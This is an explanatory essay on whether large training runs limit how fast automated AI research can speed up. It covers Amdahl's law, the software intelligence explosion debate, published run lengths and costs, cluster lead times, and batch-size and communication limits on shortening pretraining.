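# Large training runs as a limit on how fast AI research can go

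## Small experiments, large training runs and the two views

Companies that build large language models run thousands of experiments, most of them small, to find out which changes to their software help. They then produce a new model in a few enormous training runs, which occupy their largest clusters of chips for weeks or months. AI systems now do a growing share of the experimental work, including writing the code, starting the runs and reading the results. People who study AI progress disagree about how much this speeds up the whole process. Some expect the time from first idea to finished model to keep shrinking, while others expect the enormous runs to limit how short it can get once everything else is fast.

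### How an idea reaches a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes them little by little until the model's output comes close to what its builders want. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and do it on graphics processors (GPUs), thousands of which make up a cluster. The wall-clock time, meaning the time that passes on the calendar, also depends on how many GPUs share the work. A job of 1,000 GPU-hours takes about six weeks on one GPU and ten hours on a hundred, provided the work divides cleanly.

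Suppose a researcher has an idea for a better optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual first step is a small experiment, which runs for minutes to days on a few chips and uses a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a leading model. The researcher trains a small model once with the old rule and once with the new one, then compares the loss, a score that is lower when the model is better at predicting text it did not see in training.

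Most ideas fail at this point. One that succeeds may still fail in a bigger model, so the researcher repeats the comparison with perhaps ten times the compute, then ten times more, to see whether the advantage grows, holds or fades. The largest of these tests is the near-frontier experiment, which uses a fixed, sizeable fraction of the compute of the laboratory's current largest run. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, put the fraction at 1% in a comment under his essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If a laboratory has total compute C_t and its largest run takes C_f, it can run E = 100 × C_t / C_f experiments of this size. A laboratory with four times the compute of its largest run could run 400. Davidson guessed that E has shrunk a little over the past decade, because laboratories' largest runs grew faster than the compute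 available for experiments.

Ideas that survive testing go into the recipe for a frontier-scale run, one that uses a large share of a leading laboratory's biggest cluster to produce its next top model. Changes that help separately can clash, so the team has to work out how to combine them before it commits the cluster. Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. In this stage the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training procedure adjusts it according to how well each attempt scores. RL can also use a large share of the cluster, in which case it counts as a frontier-scale run too. Finally, staff test what the model can do and how it misbehaves, and they may have to repeat one or two earlier stages if the results are bad. The laboratory's research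 compute is the computation it uses for all these experiments, excluding the final training.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives an idea of how far software can shrink an experiment. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU, until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, roughly the level of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The target and hardware stay the same, so the gains have to come from software. The contest grew out of a project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, whose version took 45 minutes in 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record had fallen to three minutes by January 2025. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg reported in *N-gram hinted language modeling* a run of 6.7 seconds. The previous best was 39.9 seconds, and Karpathy's version took about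 400 times as long as the new run.

It is less clear how much of this would help a frontier-scale run. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that most of the contest's gains came from needing fewer FLOP, and a smaller part from better use of the chips. Needing fewer FLOP is software progress in the usual sense, in which better algorithms and data reach the same capability with less training compute. (A run's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.) But METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned that training a model of 124 million parameters probably looks very different from what matters above 100 billion. For example, Brunborg's record uses a lookup table of which words tend to follow which phrases in the training data, and the small model uses the table's suggestions as hints. This helps a model that has only seconds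 to learn, whereas a frontier model has months. However, the Muon optimizer, which contestants invented for the speedrun, was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. So ideas from small experiments can carry over to very large runs, though few of the speedrun's ideas have done so.

AI agents can already do small experiments of this sort in bulk. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, published by Prime Intellect in May 2026, describes two coding agents that spent two weeks on a related contest to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. They made about 10,000 runs, averaging 1.4 GPU-hours each, whereas no laboratory could try 10,000 variants of a frontier-scale run. The agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. In a later round, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best of 18 models needed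 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap to a human record that had also improved by then.

### Amdahl's law and a twelve-month cycle

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what extra processors can do for a program. If a fraction p of the original running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

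However large s gets, the factor never exceeds 1 / (1 − p). The same arithmetic applies to any sequence of tasks, research included.

Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months for each new model, nine for small-scale work and then three for the training run, so p is 0.75. If AI makes the small-scale work ten times faster, the nine months become 0.9 and the cycle takes 3.9 months, a speedup of about 3.1. Even if the small-scale work took no time, the cycle would still take three months, so speeding up this part can make the cycle at most four times faster. The table also includes a run half as long and research that overlaps with the run.

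| Case | Small-scale work (months) | Large run (months) | Idea to finished model (months) | Interval between models if research overlaps the run (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Small-scale work 10 times faster | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Small-scale work instantaneous | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 times faster, run halved | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Instantaneous, run halved | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

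*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by computer scientists at Princeton, uses Amdahl's law to argue that even a hundredfold speedup in the parts of research that suit AI would speed up overall progress only a little if many bottlenecks remain. Whether the overall gain is small depends on p. In the twelve-month example, a hundredfold speedup shortens the cycle to 3.09 months. That is almost four times as fast, and most people would not call that a small gain. If the large run took six of the twelve months, the same speedup would not quite double the pace.

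Halving the length of the training run saves 1.5 months of the original twelve-month cycle, or an eighth. Once everything else is ten times faster, the cycle takes 3.9 months and the run accounts for 77% of it, so halving the run saves 1.5 months out of 3.9. Speeding up small experiments therefore gives a laboratory a much stronger reason to shorten its training runs.

Researchers can also start on the next model before the current run finishes. If they start on the day the run begins, the interval between models equals the length of the small-scale work or the run, whichever is longer. That interval is nine months before the tenfold speedup and three months after it. The cluster then goes straight from one run to the next, and only a shorter run can reduce the interval further. But researchers now have time for more than three rounds of small-scale work during each run, so each new model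 can include more improvements than its predecessor did. Amdahl's law leaves out these extra improvements because it assumes a fixed amount of work per cycle.

There are limits to how much research labs can do during a large training run. Experiments need chips, and a run that fills the cluster leaves few free. Some research also has to wait for the finished model, especially when that model is supposed to do the research.

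### The two views

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson argue for what can be called the compounding-loop view. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without additional hardware. Eth and Davidson name two obstacles to it: a fixed amount of compute limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and each new generation of AI could take months to train. They argue that efficiency gains address both. They cite an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 (with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen), and after weighing other evidence they settle on roughly six. Each doubling halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, in large runs as well as small ones. If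 automated researchers brought the doubling time down to a month or two, which is Eth and Davidson's ballpark figure, a laboratory could match the result of the example's three-month run in six weeks, and soon afterwards in three, and Amdahl's ceiling would rise each time.

For progress to accelerate, the loop also has to more than offset diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson give a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before.

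The best-known story built on this kind of loop is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems improve themselves and reach superintelligence within a few years.

One objection is that a laboratory can use a gain in efficiency to get a better model from a run of the same length, instead of shortening the run. Eth and Davidson grant that developers get much more excited about better models. A laboratory that uses every doubling in efficiency to improve capability will keep having three-month runs indefinitely. But this habit is a choice, and it formed when small-scale work was slow and a few months of training added relatively little delay. In Davidson's model, from *Will the need to retrain AI models from scratch block a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), training runs get progressively shorter, so retraining slows the acceleration without stopping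 it.

People who hold the bottleneck-shift view can accept that small experiments can be run quickly and still doubt how much a laboratory learns from them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) separates advances that already help at small scale from advances that help only with a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs, is of the second kind. The first tests, in 2019, used mainly small models, where memory was not scarce, so the design seemed to offer little. It became an important optimization as models grew. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, and his colleagues reviewed the literature, ran some small tests of their own, and concluded that the largest past advances, above all the transformer architecture, also depended on compute in this way. If they are right, an automated researcher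 that relied on small experiments would probably reject an advance as important as the transformer, even after thousands of tests.

Ege Erdil, formerly of the research institute Epoch AI, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. His argument centres on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute. When it is low, a million extra researchers with no extra chips soon have nothing useful to do. Epoch AI argued that a software-driven acceleration would last only until compute ran short, a claim that Davidson quotes and disputes in Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks. Epoch AI added that there is no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other in AI research.

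Davidson has objected to Josephson's argument on the grounds that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are now fewer runs at the true frontier. Josephson calls this a fair point but replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small beside a run the size of GPT-4's but vast by the standards of a few years ago, and such experiments probably give enough signal to pick out the compute-dependent ideas. Josephson concedes a good deal here, because if this is right, a laboratory can make discoveries without a full frontier-scale run, as long as its experiments grow along with the frontier.

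Most people on both sides hold intermediate positions. Eth and Davidson expect both of the obstacles they discuss to slow progress, and claim only that plausible workarounds exist. Josephson thinks that meaningful progress can continue on fixed hardware. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anson Ho calls a software intelligence explosion plausible but uncertain. He finds that some earlier analyses underestimated past software progress, which makes an explosion look too unlikely, but also ignored innovations that help only at scale, which makes it look too likely. Ho and Parker Whitfill had already argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realize. The two sides still disagree about how large the slowdown would be and whether it would arrive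 before or after a very large jump in capability.

### Three questions that get run together

One question is how long a large run takes, which depends on the FLOP required, the number of chips and how well the work divides among them. Run length is the easiest of the three to measure, and people often quote it as if it settled the other two questions. But a three-month run that happens once a year need not delay research if other work continues during it.

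How much large runs slow research depends on how many of them it needs. If a laboratory needs only the final run for each model, large runs add only a fixed delay per generation. If every important idea has to pass a near-frontier experiment, the number of ideas a laboratory can check depends on E. For example, if E is 400 and each idea needs four such experiments, the laboratory can check 100 ideas, whether its AI systems propose 200 or two million. Because E is a ratio of two amounts of compute, better algorithms do not raise that number as long as the laboratory keeps its largest run the same size and uses the savings to get a better model.

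A delay to one large run does not necessarily delay progress by the same amount. A fault in a data centre might hold up the three-month run by a month. If the researchers keep working, every later model may come out a month late, but each will contain an extra month of findings, so progress is delayed by less than a month. If the new model was needed to carry out the next round of research, that research starts a full month late, though the laboratory can still improve the model it already has. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning or better prompting, often helped as much in a particular domain as five times the training compute.

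## Public records of how long large runs take and what they cost

Laboratories seldom publish how long their largest runs take, so most of the available figures come from leaks and outside estimates. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis used leaked data to estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days, or roughly 57 million GPU-hours. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on around 20,000 GPUs. Epoch staff have said that large runs of that period commonly lasted up to 90 days.

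### Run lengths up to 2026

*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a much fuller log for a much smaller model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. Training took about 56 days of wall-clock time, with 47 for pretraining and nine for the later stages, which include RL. The team ran some of the later stages several times to find good settings, and one job that needed 18 hours of computing took days because the cluster kept failing. The last RL run took about five days. The team then continued it for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1, by which point RL had lasted more than half as long as pretraining. The 56 days exclude the research that went into developing the training recipe.

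The length of a training run alone is a poor guide to its size. The main part of Olmo 3's pretraining used only about a million GPU-hours, on a newer chip than GPT-4's, yet it lasted almost half as long as GPT-4's run.

Epoch AI found that training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. If the largest runs had kept lengthening at that rate from 90 days in mid-2024, they would now take about six and a half months. But outsiders usually estimate three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Either the growth has slowed for the largest runs or the outside estimates are too low, and telling which would require the laboratories' own figures.

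OpenAI has disclosed more about the chips and sites it used to train its 2026 models than about how long the training took. It says it trained GPT-5.5 at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Enterprise DNA, a website relaying a report in The Information, said that OpenAI finished pretraining the model, then codenamed Spud, on 24 March, and that chief executive Sam Altman told staff it would be ready in a few weeks. SemiAnalysis claimed in April that the training at Abilene, OpenAI's flagship site, was RL rather than pretraining. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It came from what OpenAI called its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of plans to bring four times as much hardware online.

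### The longest run worth starting

A run can be too long to be worthwhile, because a rival who starts later will have better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget and must finish a model by a fixed date. It starts T years before that date, with the hardware and algorithms of the day, and keeps them until the end. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a rate g a year, each year of waiting multiplies what the laboratory gets from a day of training by e^g. The effective compute it has accumulated by the deadline is then proportional to

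T × e^(−gT).

A longer run raises T but lowers e^(−gT), because starting earlier means using an older recipe. The slope of T × e^(−gT) is (1 − gT) × e^(−gT), which reaches zero at T = 1/g. Extending the run beyond that length loses more in quality than it gains in training time.

Sevilla and colleagues calculated a limit of about three and a half years from hardware progress alone. Including software progress, based on an old estimate from computer vision, lowered it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later redid the calculation with newer figures. Software progress of 3 times a year corresponds to g = ln 3, or 1.10, and hardware that gets 1.35 times cheaper a year adds ln 1.35, or 0.30. The sum is 1.40, so the limit is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It estimates that actual runs would reach the limit around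 May 2027 if they kept lengthening at the old pace.

A laboratory that expects more money next year has another reason to wait, which cuts the limit on run length to 6.5 months under the original growth rates. It could also start now and add new chips during the run. Sevilla and colleagues added that case in May 2026 and found a limit of 10.2 months.

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. At today's rates, a three-month run gets 67% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run that ends on the same day, so a laboratory that wants its model early gives up only a third of the effective compute. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up software progress while hardware keeps improving at 1.35 times a year. "Ten times faster" means that ten years' worth of software progress happens in one year.

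| Pace of software progress | Longest worthwhile run | Effective compute from a three-month run, compared with the best run for the same deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year, as now | 8.6 months | 67% |
| Three times faster | 3.3 months | 99% |
| Ten times faster | 1.1 months | 46% |

If software progress speeds up tenfold, the limit on run length falls to about a month. A three-month run would then achieve less than half as much as a one-month run, despite using almost three times as many chip-hours. But a threefold speedup would hardly matter to a lab whose runs already last three months.

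This calculation assumes that every gain found in small experiments works at full scale as soon as someone finds it, and that the recipe stays fixed once the run begins. A laboratory that can add new findings partway through a run, or during the RL that follows, has less reason to start over. The formula leaves out preparation time and any minimum run length that batch size or slow RL attempts might impose. Davidson's growth model includes a similar shortening of runs.

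Some evidence also suggests that developers do not think this way. In 2023 Epoch researchers and Harvard students tested the formula against 95 past runs as part of a mentorship project. The longest run had lasted six months, which exceeded the tightest version of the limit (5.4 months, with growing budgets included) but none of the others. However, developers had used chips that were two and a half years old on average, and the data showed no trade-off between run length and hardware quality. New chips arrive only every year or two, so waiting a few weeks for a better one usually gains nothing. People associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, said that progress was too hard to predict to plan around. The team concluded with more than 95% confidence that the formula did not describe how developers had chosen their run lengths, though it still found the limits plausible.

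Epoch replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expected a limit of around a year to roughly hold, as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating when a long run becomes wasteful than for predicting what a laboratory will do. The one-month figure shows how strong the incentive to shorten runs could become, and competition over release dates would probably also encourage shorter runs.

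### Larger models instead of shorter runs

If software progress is 3 times a year, three years of it would have cut the compute needed to train another GPT-4 to a twenty-seventh, and the original cluster could have finished the run in three and a half days. Laboratories trained more capable models instead. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, and more chips, faster chips and better use of them account for the remaining factor of about 3.6. Drawing on Epoch AI's data, Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

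Magic, a small company, faced the same choice on a smaller scale. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that its recipe matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP and at a cost of about half a million dollars. Instead of stopping there, Magic scaled the run up tenfold, to about $4 million, got a lower loss than any openly available pretrained model, and announced that it would keep scaling.

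The formula for the longest worthwhile run helps explain why runs grew longer as well as larger. Below 8.6 months, extra time is still worthwhile even though the training recipe becomes more outdated. For example, going from three months to four raises effective compute at the deadline by about 19%.

The publication Transformer reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI could get comparable gains from RL on reasoning for much less. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run on the scale of earlier jumps between GPT models would have used about half of them for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed the chips to serve its users and run experiments.

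### Final runs in the research budget

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that three companies each spent less than a quarter of their R&D compute budget on the final training, including RL, of the models they released. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. OpenAI's share was about $500 million out of $5 billion. OpenAI spent the rest on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

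MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research spending on compute, $141 million and $216 million, when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs themselves. They took the FLOP for each model released in a matching period, which they started one quarter later because companies spend the compute before the release, and converted it with

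cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. For example, a training run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 25% utilization, takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Denain and Wu did not know the utilization or price, so they drew both at random 50,000 times from plausible ranges, mostly 15% to 35% for utilization and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for price.

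The results are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the estimate for MiniMax's final runs, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12%. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to waste more chip time on things like failed jobs and debugging.

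A training run can use a small share of the annual budget and still take much of the year, because its cost depends on the number of chips as well as the time. If OpenAI's final runs had used all of its research chips, 9.6% of a year's spending would have paid for 35 days. With half of the chips it would have paid for 70 days, and with a quarter, 140 days. For the same cost, a run on fewer chips therefore delays the finished model far more.

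Besides small experiments, the other 90% includes training unreleased models, some of which may have been very large, and scaling tests that may have been near the frontier. Denain and Wu's figures do not separate these from the small experiments. They do suggest that a laboratory that tests more efficiently could free a lot of compute, since exploration costs several times as much as the final runs.

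### Lead times for larger clusters

A laboratory that wants to halve the length of a run without giving up any compute needs about twice as many chips on it. It can take them from experiments or from its users, or it can get new ones, which takes longer the more it wants. Epoch AI estimated the lead times at different levels of investment:

| Investment in compute | What the laboratory has to wait for | Lead time |
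|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On average, ten times as much compute adds about a year to the lead time. Builders can sometimes build faster than this. xAI finished its Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Epoch AI thinks lead times will still slow the growth of compute, though for a year or two laboratories can keep enlarging their training runs by using a bigger share of the chips they already have.

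New hardware would be slow to arrive after a sudden speedup in research. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If AI made small experiments ten times faster over a few months, the next large run would still mostly use clusters ordered before the speedup. Until more arrived, a laboratory would have to shorten its runs with better software or take chips from other work.

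### Releases between pretraining runs

Laboratories release new models more often than they could complete full-length frontier pretraining runs one after another, because they can apply RL to the same pretrained (base) model more than once. For example, Olmo 3.1 came from 21 more days of RL on an existing model.

For OpenAI, the best evidence is a chart by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the loss of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the chart shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, so most of the improvement must have come after pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining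 loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to RL. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also published a loss curve for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he stresses that loss does not capture the RL stage.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how fast models improve without a better base model. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading laboratories, a company that stopped improving its base models would still progress at about half its previous pace. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if everyone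 had to rely on RL at once.

The 2026 releases that reused a base are harder to identify. Between February and late November, OpenAI released at least GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. At three to four months each, five full-length pretraining runs in a row would have taken 15 to 20 months, so some of these models must have shared a base, come from smaller runs, or been pretrained at the same time on different chips. gw infers a gap of five to six months between the bases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 came out less than twelve weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so it either reused Astra's base or had started pretraining well before Astra's release. The chart can't show whether two models share a base, because different bases can have the same loss. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 score about the same, and some outsiders wondered whether they shared a base, but the report that Spud finished pretraining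 in March is evidence against this.

Pretraining progress sped up in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small.

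According to gw, the jump does not require a sudden speedup in research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company also had a lot of new compute. If this is right, OpenAI waited up to two years for a large run that could use some of its findings, although RL kept improving its models in the meantime. A deliberate wait can be much shorter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a statement that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

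## Engineering limits on shortening a large run

Once a laboratory has its recipe and its chips, the length of a pretraining run follows mostly from arithmetic:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization).

A run of 10^27 FLOP on 200,000 H100s would take about 167 days if training achieved 35% of the chips' peak speed, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster would do about 6.9 × 10^19 useful operations a second and need 14.4 million seconds. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest recent runs took somewhat less time.

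### What each change would save

| Change to the example | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| None | 167 days |
| Utilization of 50% | 117 days |
| Utilization of 100% | 59 days |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 84 days |
| Half as many FLOP | 84 days |
| Twice as many chips | 84 days |
| Chips that train 1.9 times as fast | 88 days |

The number of FLOP could fall the most. Magic's recipe cuts it fiftyfold, which suggests that some laboratories still use far more than they need.

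Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so a laboratory that starts at 35% can speed up a run by at most a factor of 2.9 by raising it. The actual gain will be smaller, because chips have to wait for data and for one another. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each number it reads many times. Large blocks of work allow much more of this reuse than small ones.

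Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles an H100's peak speed, but a laboratory can make that switch only once. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that Meta had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 16-bit, and expected frontier runs to move to 8-bit by 2030. The gain may also be smaller. Denain and Wu put the 8-bit peak at about 1.5 times the 16-bit peak, which would give 109 days in the example. Using fewer than 8 bits would be faster still, but it would also round every number more coarsely, and at some point the errors harm the model.

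The last row of the table uses a figure from Together AI, which rents out GPUs. The company advertises that Nvidia's newer B200 chips, running Together AI's software, train a 70-billion-parameter model 90% faster than H100s do.

Together, 50% utilization, 8-bit arithmetic and half the FLOP would cut the run to 29 days on the same 200,000 chips. Adding chips would shorten the run further, but only up to a point.

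### Batch size and the number of steps

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change the model's parameters to predict it better, and update them once. Each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so the steps can't run at the same time. With more chips, a laboratory can process a larger batch in the same time. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how to change the parameters, so the run needs fewer steps. But once the estimate is good, more text barely improves it. The batch size at which the benefit starts to fade quickly is called the critical batch size.

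In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a simple formula. A step with batch size b achieves a fraction 1 / (1 + B/b) of what a step with an unlimited batch would achieve, where B is the critical batch size. If B stayed the same throughout training, a run would need

steps = S × (1 + B/b) and data = D × (1 + b/B),

where S is the smallest possible number of steps and D is the smallest possible amount of data. The table shows the result if chips increase in line with the batch, so that each step takes equally long.

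| Batch size | Chips | Steps | Data, and therefore FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1 unit | 11 × S | 1.1 × D |
| Critical | 10 units | 2 × S | 2 × D |
| Ten times critical | 100 units | 1.1 × S | 11 × D |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes the run 5.5 times faster. The second makes it only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times as much computation. After that, even unlimited chips would shorten the run by less than a tenth. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) concludes that the largest batch a cluster can handle may be a poor choice.

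B changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly at different points in training and found a similar trend in models with one billion and seven billion parameters. They then trained the smaller model with a batch size that started small and grew with the critical size. It reached a slightly better loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. A laboratory with enough chips for the larger batches could therefore save up to 43% of its training time, so the apparently fixed number of steps is partly due to a cautious choice of batch size.

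Larger runs can also use larger batches, though not in proportion. *Power Lines* (2025) reports that the critical batch size depends on the number of tokens in the training data (a token is a word or part of a word) and hardly at all on the size of the model. It quotes one fit, from a model with 302 million parameters, in which the critical batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.47. On that fit, ten times as much data would allow a batch about three times as large, so the run would need 3.4 times as many steps. The serial part of pretraining therefore grows as runs grow, however many chips the laboratory has.

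### Moving data between chips

Engineers can also make each step faster by using more chips, giving different chips different parts of the batch, different layers of the model, or different pieces of the large tables of numbers within a layer. Each method has drawbacks. If eight groups of chips hold successive layers and the batch passes through in eight portions, the groups sit idle 47% of the time, because later groups wait for the first portion to reach them and earlier groups finish before the last portion is done. With 64 portions the idle time falls to 10%, but each portion is smaller, so the chips read more from memory for every multiplication. Newer schedules can remove the idle time but need more memory.

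Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated how large a run can get before these methods are no longer enough, even combined. A test would have needed millions of GPUs, so they used a theoretical model to find the fastest way to divide each run. For a three-month run on H100s, they found that utilization starts to fall substantially at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Beyond about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a three-month run becomes impossible at any utilization because signals take too long to pass between chips.

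In their formulas, the largest possible run grows with the square of the time available, because a larger model also gives the chips more work to divide. The shortest possible time for a run therefore grows with the square root of its size. The 10^27 FLOP example is a twentieth of the first limit, so it could be shortened to about 20 days (three months divided by the square root of 20) before communication began to waste the chips' time. That would take at least 570,000 H100s at full speed, and more at realistic utilization.

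Because of the square root, better algorithms also lower this minimum by less than they lower the FLOP. If they cut the FLOP to a quarter by shrinking the model and its data together, the run takes a quarter of the time on the same cluster, but the minimum only halves.

The absolute minimum is much shorter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed nine microseconds for each multiplication and the communication around it. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 of these multiplications in a row per step, which take 3.6 milliseconds. At their batch size of four million tokens, the example run would need about 14 million steps and take 14 hours. In its own estimate, also from 2024, Epoch AI assumed slower links, with delays of up to 400 microseconds per layer, but batches of 60 million tokens. With 100 layers, the example run would then take 11 hours.

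These are historical estimates, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that the limits could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Their most important assumption is that the critical batch size grows as training compute to the power 1/6. With a power of about 1/3, which one Chinese laboratory had reported, the first limit rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The fit quoted in *Power Lines* implies a power of about 0.24 if data grows with the square root of compute, as it does in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model. That is between the two powers and somewhat closer to the more cautious 1/6. Money would probably run out before the higher limits mattered, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

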